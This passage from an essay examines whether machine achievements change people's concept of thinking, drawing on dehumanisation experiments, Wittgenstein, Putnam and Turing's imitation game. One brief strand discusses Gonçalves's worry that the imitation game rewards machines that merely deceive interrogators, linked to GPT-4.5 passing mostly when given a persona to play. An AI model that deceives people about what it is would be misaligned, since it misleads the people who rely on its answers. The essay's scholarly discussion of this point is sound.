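This result differs from the reclassification of arithmetic. Readers of the AI article rated logic and language just as essential to being human as readers of the tree article did, although Santoro and Monin had predicted that the AI article would lower ratings of these shared traits. Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), they compared their finding to pocket calculators making mental algebra irrelevant as a sign of intelligence. The comparison goes further than their data, because it describes a fall in one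 skill's standing and they observed only a rise in the standing of others. Logic would lose importance only relative to love or humour. Perhaps a real fall takes decades, or happens only when people no longer need the skill.

It is also hard to tell how much the effect matters outside the laboratory. With about 400 people in each group, a difference of roughly a seventh of a standard deviation would be statistically significant, but a change that small in someone's opinions would be hard to notice in conversation. Participants gave their ratings soon after reading one article, so the study doesn't show whether the change lasted a week. Santoro and Monin also did not include "thinking" among the 20 traits, so the nearest evidence about Turing's word is that ratings of "using logic" did not change.

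Santoro and Monin's participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT became widely known. Anyone listing the traits that machines lack might now be less confident about including a sense of humour. Santoro and Monin wondered whether people who routinely use chatbots still feel threatened by them. No independent team seems to have published a replication of the AI effect, although a related 2020 study also found that people stressed what machines lack.

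### How people rate their own minds

In an online survey reported in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2024), 133 people rated their own agency (the ability to do things) and experience (the ability to feel), and how unique to humans each ability is. They then read examples of ChatGPT answering difficult questions and gave the ratings again. The second time, they rated their own agency and experience higher and considered both abilities less unique to humans.

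The fall in uniqueness need not contradict the AI effect, because Jacobs and colleagues asked a different question from Santoro and Monin. A trait can be essential to humans without being unique to them, such as having a heart, or unique to them without being essential, such as writing limericks. Someone impressed by ChatGPT could decide, without contradiction, that feeling is central to being human and that humans may not be the only ones who feel.

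It is harder to explain why participants came to see feeling as less unique to humans, when they had only seen a chatbot answer hard questions. They may have assumed that thinking and feeling come together, so that evidence of one in a machine made the other seem less exclusive to humans. Some of the change could also come from answering the same questions twice, since the study had no comparison group that did so but read something else in between.

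### When people come to seem more like machines

Drawing on experiments, Kim and McGill (2024) propose in *AI-induced dehumanization* that when a machine seems to have emotions, people mentally place it closer to humans. Because people still credit the machine with less of a mind than a person, they suggest, this lowers people's estimate of other humans. Kim and McGill call this assimilation-induced dehumanisation, where "dehumanisation" means seeing other people as having somewhat less capacity to think or feel, without necessarily despising them.

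In the first experiment, 195 people watched a short film of Atlas, a two-legged robot, either dancing or doing parkour. Everyone read the same description of it as a rescue robot. Those who saw it dance rated it as having more of a mind, 3.29 against 2.81 on a seven-point scale. They were also slightly more willing to support three schemes that made workers' lives worse: replacing factory meals with shakes, housing staff in tiny capsule rooms, and tracking warehouse workers' every movement with a wristband. Their average support was 3.04, against 2.64 among those who saw the parkour, so both groups were on the whole opposed. The two groups did not differ detectably in their general liking for humanity or desire for power, which counts against the idea that a threatening robot had put people in a bad mood.

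The second experiment tested whether a robot could be too unlike people for this to happen. Half of the 451 participants read that the robot also had infrared, ultraviolet, X-ray and thermal vision. All participants then rated people in general on descriptions such as "mechanical and cold, like a robot". Scores in the table range from 1 to 7, and a higher score means more dehumanisation.

| Robot's abilities in the description | After watching it dance | After watching it do parkour |
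|---|---|---|
| Comparable to a person's | 3.32 | 2.99 |
| With the extra kinds of vision | 2.83 | 3.16 |

The dancing robot made people seem less human when it had ordinary abilities, but more human when it had X-ray vision. Kim and McGill use this reversal to reject the alternative explanation that superior machines make humans look incompetent. If that were the cause, the robot with X-ray vision should have lowered people's ratings most.

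A further experiment, with 651 participants, used three invented medical services to separate emotional from intellectual ability. Intellectual ability alone did not make a machine humanlike enough to change how participants saw people. Those who read about a therapy program that responds to subtle emotions scored 3.12 for dehumanisation. Those who read about a program that makes complex diagnoses scored 2.92, which was not reliably different from the 2.86 for a simple program that summarises questionnaires.

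In the fourth experiment, 280 people read an article on AI that ended by saying either that AI can "feel" emotions and respond with empathy, or that it cannot. They then rated AI and an ordinary stranger on a scale from 0 (an object with no intelligence) to 100 (a mature human being). Those who read about empathetic AI rated AI at 41 and the stranger at 78, compared with 27 and 83 in the other group. Assimilation therefore narrowed the gap by 20 points, about 14 from rating AI higher and about 6 from rating the person lower.

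The same participants could enter a draw for a 25-dollar gift card. Before choosing between Amazon and Costco cards, they read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses. Of those who had read about empathetic AI, 65 per cent still chose Amazon, compared with 52 per cent of the others. Kim and McGill conclude that the first group cared less about the workers. A choice with real money is better evidence than a rating, but an enthusiastic article about AI may also have made a technology company more attractive, regardless of what its readers thought of warehouse staff.

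### Contrast or assimilation

Psychologists use the inclusion/exclusion model to explain when a comparison makes two things seem more alike and when it makes them seem more different. Thinking of one example changes how people judge its whole category, and the direction of the change depends on whether they count the example as a typical member. Thinking about a politician in a scandal makes people trust politicians in general less, because they include that politician in the category. An extreme example instead becomes a standard of comparison. In one study, people rated themselves as more athletic after comparing themselves with the retired racing driver Niki Lauda, and as less athletic after the same comparison with the basketball player Michael Jordan.

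On this account, people treat a machine that seems to feel much as they do as a weak example of a person, which lowers their idea of the average human. If a machine seems alien, because it has X-ray eyes or because people see machines as a rival group, they don't count it as a person, and human qualities stand out by contrast. Santoro and Monin's article about AI advances fits the rival case better, and its readers stressed what AI lacked.

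The account would be worthless if psychologists decided only afterwards which machines count as typical. Kim and McGill registered their studies in advance and predicted that the robot with extra vision would reverse the effect, so the account has passed at least one real test. It is harder to apply to a chatbot, which may talk like a sympathetic friend and also answer in seconds a question that would take an expert a week. The account gives no way to predict which of these features people will focus on.

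The way a chatbot is presented may affect what kind of mind people attribute to it, although the evidence conflicts. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, found that people credited language models with more mental capacities after watching a short video that presented them as companions. Stone found no difference in the minds readers attributed to the models when news stories used humanlike rather than computational metaphors. A direct suggestion of friendship may have a stronger effect than a journalist's choice of metaphor. Loneliness may also matter. Jacobs, in *Artificial minds and real beliefs* (doctoral thesis, 2025), found that lonelier people attributed more feeling to language models, though not more agency, and that this depended on how much they had already encountered the models.

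The AI effect and assimilation could also happen in the same person. Santoro and Monin measured what people think a human being ought to have, and Kim and McGill measured how much of it people see in others. Someone who reads about affectionate chatbots might rate love as more essential to being human while judging that strangers feel less. Other people would then seem to fall further short of what a human should be. Nobody has yet measured both effects in one experiment.

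If Kim and McGill are right that apparent emotion is what matters, assimilation should be uncommon now, at least in the United States, because most Americans say that AI doesn't feel. It should spread if that opinion weakens, starting with people who treat a chatbot as a companion. A survey could test this by asking the same people over several years how much they think chatbots and strangers feel. None of these experiments compared countries, so the survey would need to include places where people talk to and about machines differently.

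## Does the concept of thinking change, or only the word?

In one 2026 poll, more than half of the Americans who took part said that AI thinks at least as well as the average person. But people can start to use a word differently without changing their minds about anything. To show that machines change the idea of human thinking, one needs an argument that leads from what machines do to what people believe about themselves:

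1. People learn what "thinking" means from human cases, such as adding up a bill, choosing a chess move or proving a theorem.
2. Machines come to do what people do in those cases.
3. People then respond in one of three ways. They admit the machines as thinkers, they drop the activity from the list of things that take thought, or they split the concept, so that people think in one sense and machines in another.
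4. Each of these responses changes people's idea of human thinking.
5. So what machines achieve changes people's idea of human thinking.

People have responded in all three ways. Lee Sedol admitted a machine to the concept when he called AlphaGo creative. Hofstadter dropped an activity from it when he decided that chess doesn't require thought. Kasparov split it when he said Deep Blue was intelligent only in the way an alarm clock is. The fifth step follows from the other four, so the argument depends on whether those four are true.

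### Three kinds of change

When people change how they use a word, they may apply it to different things, rely on different criteria for applying it, or form new beliefs about what it names. These changes often happen together, but one can occur without the others.

In 1936 "computer" meant a person who calculated for a living, and within a few decades it meant a machine. The criterion for using the word changed from doing a certain job to being a certain kind of device. The job disappeared and its name passed to the machines, but nobody had discovered that the women in Comrie's office weren't really computing. If "thinking" changed only in this way, Turing's forecast about how people would talk could come true without anyone having learned anything about minds.

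Europeans long counted whales as fish, until the Swedish naturalist Carl Linnaeus grouped them with the mammals in 1758. The word "whale" still referred to the same animals, but beliefs about them changed. The word "fish" now had stricter criteria and covered fewer animals. Ordinary speech changed much more slowly. In 1818 a New York jury considered whether a law on the inspection of fish oil applied to whale oil. A leading naturalist testified that whales are not fish, but the jury decided that the law applied.

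Oil merchants could use living in the sea and having fins as their criterion for a fish. Naturalists had a reason to classify animals by whether they suckle their young, because an animal that does so also has lungs, warm blood and a four-chambered heart, whereas much less follows from living in the sea. So a new criterion can be better or worse than the old one in a way that a new name can't. Much of the dispute about thinking is over whether machines have given people a similar reason to change their criterion for it.

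### What people learn the word from

In 1939 Turing attended the Cambridge lectures of the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein and often argued with him there. In *Philosophical Investigations*, published posthumously in 1953, Wittgenstein considers the protest that a machine surely can't think, and denies that it is an empirical statement. He says that we say only of a human being, and of what is like one, that it thinks. The protest then resembles "You can't checkmate anyone at draughts", which is a statement about the rules of the game, not about how well anyone plays.

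On this view, people learn the word from human beings, and the activities in step 1 are only some of the things they see human beings do. Wolfe Mays, a philosopher at Manchester and the early critic who answered Turing by quoting a dictionary, took a similar position. In *Can Machines Think?* (1952), he wrote that people think and exercise their will "because they sense and feel". He thought that if a machine announced it had toothache, we might suppose there was a gramophone record inside.

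Wittgenstein's phrase "what is like one" leaves open which likeness matters. A chatbot resembles a person in conversation but in almost nothing else. *Why Life is Necessary for Mind* (2010) argues that only living creatures literally have psychological states, and no present machine is alive. This claim is plausible for pain, since a dog that yelps has a body to protect, but less plausible for finding a proof, which doesn't obviously depend on being alive. Most Americans seem to draw a similar line, because many who say AI thinks deny that it feels.

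Wittgenstein's remark also can't show that a new way of speaking is a mistake, because it only describes a practice, and the description will be out of date if people come to say that machines think. The first step of the argument is true but incomplete. People do learn "thinking" from human cases, but those cases involve someone who is alive, who feels, and who can say afterwards what they were thinking about. A machine that adds up a bill matches only one part of those cases.

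### Whether machines do the same thing

Mays allowed that engineers might one day build a machine that behaved indistinguishably from a person, but he denied that such a machine would think. A man who picks the winner of the Derby by sticking a pin into the racing page has not used judgement, even if an expert names the same horse. Mays also imagined a machine that solved the pattern puzzles in intelligence tests faster than children. One could work out its IQ, he wrote, yet nobody would seriously call it intelligent, because what matters is "not what it does, but how it does it".

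The two examples are not equally good. We give the man no credit because the pin won't work next week, whereas a machine that solves one new puzzle after another isn't lucky. Mays had another reason to deny that the machine thinks. A logical machine listed every possible combination of the premises, eliminated the inconsistent ones and displayed the rest, so "insight does not come in at all". But people also work by elimination when they solve a sudoku or rule out suspects in a detective story. If elimination isn't thinking, some of what people do with great concentration isn't thinking either.

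Simon and Newell took the opposite view of step 2 in their 1958 dispute with Richard Bellman. In *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell*, Bellman (1958) called it irresponsible to talk of machines that "think", "learn" and "create" without defining the words. Simon and Newell, in *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, summed up his charges as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist". Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote them as saying that by the three words they meant "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans".

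If Simon and Newell were right, the criteria for "thinking" had not changed. Machines had met the existing ones, as a newly discovered animal may meet the criteria for being a mammal. This avoids Mays's objection that Turing's definition changed the meaning of "thinking" so much that it "has little in common with what we normally mean by it". But Simon and Newell assumed that "think" names a kind of behaviour, which Mays denied. They also didn't give Bellman the careful statement he had asked for. The Logic Theorist could build on earlier theorems, which is learning in one ordinary sense, but it could not explain a theorem to a friend, as a student who has learned it usually can. Saying that a word has its usual meaning doesn't settle which of these abilities the meaning requires.

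The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defended machine thinking in a similar way in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They start from plain descriptions of what ChatGPT does, such as answering questions and making suggestions. They argue that answering a question involves knowing something, knowing involves believing, and acting involves intending, so anyone who accepts the plain descriptions should also accept that ChatGPT has knowledge, beliefs and intentions. They leave consciousness aside. They reject the objection that a model is "just" a next-word predictor, since a low-level description of a system doesn't rule out a higher-level one. They also point out that people make things up and reason badly too.

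Answering questions is little evidence that a language model knows anything, since a railway timetable answers the question of when the next train leaves, and nobody infers that the timetable knows. The model's ability to handle questions nobody has asked before, and follow-ups to its answers, is better evidence, because a timetable answers only the questions its printer foresaw. Simon and Newell's program could only prove theorems in logic, so the case for their claim is much better now than it was in 1958.

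Guest objects to step 2 for a different reason. In her view, artefacts only appear to do people's mental work, and hiding the human thinking behind them distorts cognitive science. Human work does lie behind every example in this argument, from the grandmasters who helped tune Deep Blue to the people who wrote the text that language models learn from. But a student who learned chess from grandmasters' books still plays her own games. Having had help doesn't show that a learner isn't doing the task, though it is a reason to give the teachers some credit.

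The second step holds for results, since machines add, win at chess and prove theorems. It mostly fails for procedures, as the comparison of Deep Blue with Kasparov showed. Whether machines have done "what people do" therefore depends on whether people had been judging thought by its results or by its procedures, a choice they seldom had to make before there were machines to compare.

### Discovery, decision or reaction

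People who face a capable machine have to choose among the responses in step 3, and philosophers disagree about what kind of choice this is. Putnam (1964) began *Robots* by saying that his concern was "how we should speak about humans", and that robots mattered as a borderline case that could clarify how we talk about people.

He imagined a community of robots who speak English and know as little about their own construction as the ancient Greeks knew about the nervous system. A robot says that something "looks red" whenever a switch inside it called flip-flop 72 is on. After centuries of science, the robots discover this connection. Some of their philosophers then hold that seeing red is the same thing as having flip-flop 72 on. Others reply that the two phrases can't mean the same thing, because robots talked about red long before they had heard of flip-flops.

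Human philosophers make the same arguments about sensations and brain states. Putnam concluded that if such an argument shows that a person's sensation is different from a brain state, it also shows that a robot's "sensation" is different from its physical state. The argument therefore can't reveal something that people have and robots lack. The philosopher Kurt Baier objected that a person reports a sensation because they know they are having it, whereas the switch merely causes the robot to speak. Putnam answered that a robot, too, could correctly say that it "knows" it has the "sensation" while knowing nothing about the switch. He kept the quotation marks because he had not yet settled whether the robot was conscious.

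He went on to argue that if a robot's psychology matched a person's, no further fact would settle whether it was conscious, and people would have to decide whether to call it conscious. He favoured doing so, and compared refusing because of what the robot's body is made of to discriminating by skin colour.

Many philosophers would answer that the robot either feels something or doesn't, whatever anyone decides. That objection is weaker for thinking than for feeling, if thinking is possible without feeling. A more practical difficulty is that Putnam's argument applies only once the relevant facts are known, and for present machines they aren't. In the four-button game, for instance, language models and people turned out to have different strengths. Researchers can still discover a good deal that bears on how far machines think, and an early decision would ignore it.

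Turing's remark that intelligence is an "emotional" idea suggests a third possibility, between discovery and decision. Proudfoot (2022), in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'*, takes him to mean that intelligence is a response-dependent concept, one whose correct use depends partly on how suitable observers react. "Funny" is another such concept, since a joke that could never amuse anybody wouldn't be funny. Proudfoot relies on a passage in the 1948 report, where Turing wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself, and that people who can explain and predict its behaviour have "little temptation to imagine intelligence".

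She reconstructs his criterion as follows. A computer thinks if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted imitation game. Each part of this does some work:

- The criterion has "if" and not "only if", because Turing accepted that a thinking machine might fail.
- "In the actual world" excludes an imaginary machine that looks up every reply in a gigantic table, which nobody could build.
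- An "average" interrogator is not an expert on machines.
- "Unrestricted" means that the questions can be about almost anything, unlike in Turing's earlier game with chess.

Peter Millican thinks Turing used "emotional" to mean a prejudice to overcome. Gonçalves objects that a test of people's reactions is subjective and would encourage engineers to build machines that merely deceive. Proudfoot replies that a judgement can depend on observers and still be free of personal bias. The game hides the players, and the interrogator questions a person and a machine side by side, so a tendency to see minds everywhere should favour both equally. She notes that judges in early contests based on the game were so afraid of taking a machine for a person that they preferred to risk taking a person for a machine.

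Shlomo Danziger holds that for Turing a machine would be intelligent if society came to see it as intelligent. Proudfoot answers that Turing thought it absurd to settle the question by a poll. Turing also expected people to resist seeing machines as intelligent. In a 1952 broadcast he remarked that when a machine manages something difficult, people find its method "really rather base" and say "I wouldn't call it thinking". He didn't treat this reclassification as settling the question.

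In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, people questioned a human and a machine side by side for five minutes. They took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time when its instructions included a character to play, and 36 per cent of the time when they didn't. Someone who accepts the criterion could conclude that the model thinks, but its ability to think can't have depended on a paragraph of instructions. The results don't contradict the criterion, because it gives only a sufficient condition for thinking, and failing without the character doesn't show that the model can't think. Still, most of the difference between the two results came from acting, which gives some support to Gonçalves's worry.

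The idea that machines change what thinking is faces a special difficulty if the concept is response-dependent, meaning that whether something thinks depends on how people respond to it. Suppose a program passes with the interrogators of 1970 and fails with those of today, who know its tricks. If "average interrogator" means whoever is average at the time, the program used to think and no longer does, which is hard to believe. If it means a fixed kind of interrogator, the public's growing experience of machines doesn't affect which machines think. Either way, changed reactions are poor evidence that thinking itself has turned out to be different.

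Gonçalves thinks Turing wanted to widen the concept of thinking so that it no longer belonged to humans alone, just as astronomers had stopped tying the idea of the universe to the Earth. The evidence includes a letter of about June 1951 to the computer pioneer Beatrice Worsley, in which Turing wrote that any attempt to draw a sharp line between what brains and machines can do would fail. He added that programming a machine would never produce a man, but would produce "another species of the thinking genus".

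Proudfoot thinks it highly unlikely that Turing aimed to change ordinary usage, since he often mocked the public's attitude to machines. The letter fits Gonçalves's reading better, although Turing could have wanted philosophers and scientists to widen the concept without caring how everyone else used the word. The comparison with astronomy exaggerates how much evidence Turing had, because he proposed his new criterion before there was evidence for it. Astronomers had observations, whereas in 1950 Turing had no machine that could hold a conversation, and he described some of his own arguments as "recitations tending to produce belief".

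Kabbach uses rarity to explain why people so often stop counting an activity as intelligent once a machine can do it, a pattern that decisions and reactions don't account for. In everyday use, he argues, "intelligent" means exceptional, and people call a skill exceptional only if they value it and few have it. When a machine makes the skill available to nearly everyone, it is no longer rare and so no longer counts as intelligent, though people may value it as much as before. He suggests that spellcheckers and search engines may be doing this to spelling and general knowledge, and expects language models to do it to many other skills. Researchers who build machines to study intelligence would then keep changing what counts as intelligent.

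Rarity explains how we use the word "intelligent" better than how we use "thinking". We often use "intelligent" to rank people, but everybody thinks, so thinking can't owe its status to being rare. Rarity doesn't explain the case of chess well either. When Hofstadter changed his mind in 1996 about whether chess requires thought, Deep Blue was a single special machine, and strong chess was still out of reach for almost everybody.

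### What changes in the idea of human thinking

Step 3 also leaves out a fourth response. People can keep their concept of thinking and treat the result as weaker evidence of thought. A signature on a cheque proves less once people learn that signatures can be forged, but their idea of what a signature is stays the same. Mays's man with the pin is a similar case, as is Hadari and Koberda's point that a correct proof no longer shows that its author understood something. A teacher who stops accepting essays written at home has changed her mind about essays as evidence, but her beliefs about thinking may be the same as before.

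The fourth step therefore holds only when a response makes people give up something they believed about human thinking, and that has to be worked out case by case.

People who accept that machines think may have to give up a belief about what thinking requires. In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, Masley (2026) rejects the idea that thinking, understanding and the like form a single package held together by a conscious observer inside the head. He argues that most human thinking doesn't depend on felt experience, so a machine can do it without any, and he doesn't claim that AI models feel anything. Anyone he persuades has changed their view of human thinking as well as of machines.

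But a machine that solves a problem without feeling shows only that feeling isn't necessary for solving it. People may still rely on feeling to solve the same problem, just as a clockwork clock relies on gears even though a digital clock keeps time without them. Learning how much human thinking depends on experience requires studying humans, and Masley does go on to argue from theories of the human mind.

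Mays worried that talk of thinking machines would lead us to see people as mechanical objects, and imagined a future dictatorship that treated men as "inefficient digital computers". Experiments by Kim and McGill give some support to a version of this worry, but the effect was small and came from machines that seemed to have emotions, not machines that seemed clever.

Sasha Mudd, a philosopher at the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, is concerned with a change in what people value. In a November 2026 paper, described in SmarterArticles' *The Output Standard* (2026), she criticises judging mental activity purely by its products. Engineers need some such measure to build a machine, and using it for that does no harm. It becomes harmful when people mistake it for an account of intelligence, and then when schools and employers reorganise work around it. If an essay is valued only as a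 product, writing one yourself looks wasteful when a machine can produce it more efficiently. Since the institution measures only products, it cannot tell from its measurements that anything has gone wrong.

Mudd bases her reply on Immanuel Kant's lectures on education. People learn to judge by judging and by giving reasons to others who may disagree, and over time this practice forms their character. So a machine's essay isn't a substitute for the student's, even if it is equally good. In her words, "output equivalence should not therefore be taken to entail normative substitutability". The Turkish students who practised with an ordinary chatbot are a fair example, since their practice scores rose and their exam scores fell.

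Mudd's argument doesn't depend on whether machines think. A student who copied from a chatbot would learn less than one who did the work, even if the chatbot thought as well as any mathematician. In *From Technocentrism to Humanism*, Mudd makes the stronger claim that human intelligence is spontaneous and fundamentally different from artificial intelligence. One can reject that claim and still accept everything she says about students. People were also judging thought by its products long before computers. De Prony paid for finished sheets of logarithms, and schools marked essays long before machines could generate them. Machines have made this habit more harmful, because a good product is no longer fair evidence that someone did the work.

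### A test for new criteria

In September 2026, Masley argued that this is more than the quarrel about words some people take it for. Those who deny that AI can "really think" usually draw a further conclusion, for instance that it will never discover anything new. Since then, OpenAI has released 377 mathematical results, most of them from a single prompt, and the Lean and Mathlib communities have certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude. People can still decline to call this thinking, but they can no longer conclude that AI will never discover anything new.

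Masley's rule for machines is that human words mislead when they imply abilities a machine lacks, and that avoiding them misleads when it implies that the machine lacks abilities it has. Nobody minds saying that a forklift lifts things, although only animals used to lift. The rule is sensible, but it concerns when to apply a word whose criteria are already clear. When the criteria themselves are changing, one can test the change by stating the new criterion without mentioning machines, and then asking three things:

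- Does it give acceptable answers about people?
- Does anything else follow from meeting it or failing to meet it, as lungs and warm blood followed for whales?
- Would its supporters keep it if the next machine met it?

The table applies the first two questions to changes that people have made or proposed.

| New criterion | Applied to people | What else follows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick calculation is not a sign of general intelligence | Fits, since Buxton calculated brilliantly and seemed otherwise unremarkable | The skill tells us little about a person's other abilities | Reasonable |
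| Choosing a good chess move takes no thought | Fails, since it implies that Kasparov wasn't thinking | Nothing about how people choose moves | Mistaken |
| Thinking requires insight, so elimination doesn't count | Fails for anyone who solves a sudoku by elimination | A useful distinction between two kinds of thinking | Mistaken as a rule for all thinking |
| The value of thinking lies only in its product | Fails, since copying a friend's essay would be as good as writing one | Learners who skip the work should lose nothing, which the Turkish experiment contradicts | Mistaken |
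| Thinking doesn't require felt experience | Plausible, since people understand most sentences without noticing how | Machines that feel nothing could still solve new problems | Reasonable, though not proved |

The first two rows both come from a machine's success at something people admired, but they get opposite verdicts. So one can't defend a change of criteria just by pointing to the machine, or dismiss it as a way of protecting human pride. Deep Blue disproved Hofstadter's old guess about general intelligence, but it gave nobody a reason to say that a person playing chess isn't thinking.

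The third question is the only one that depends on what people are prepared to say in advance. Someone who holds that thinking requires understanding, and can describe what a machine would have to do to show it, has a criterion that a future machine could meet, whereas a sceptic who adds a new requirement after each success has only a list of what machines can't do yet. Likewise, if no failure, however basic, would lead an enthusiast to withdraw the claim that a machine thinks, the claim is as uninformative as that sceptic's denial.

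The requirement that a thinker be alive passes the first question, since all people who think are alive. It also passes the third, because its supporters would keep it whatever a machine achieved, short of coming to life. It does worse on the second. Being alive explains why an animal has needs and can be harmed, so it helps explain pain and fear, but nobody has yet named a problem that a machine will be unable to solve because it isn't alive. Until someone does, this criterion sorts cases consistently, as the New York jury's did for whales, but gives no guidance on what a machine can work out. People who care mainly about which creatures can suffer still have a good reason to use it.
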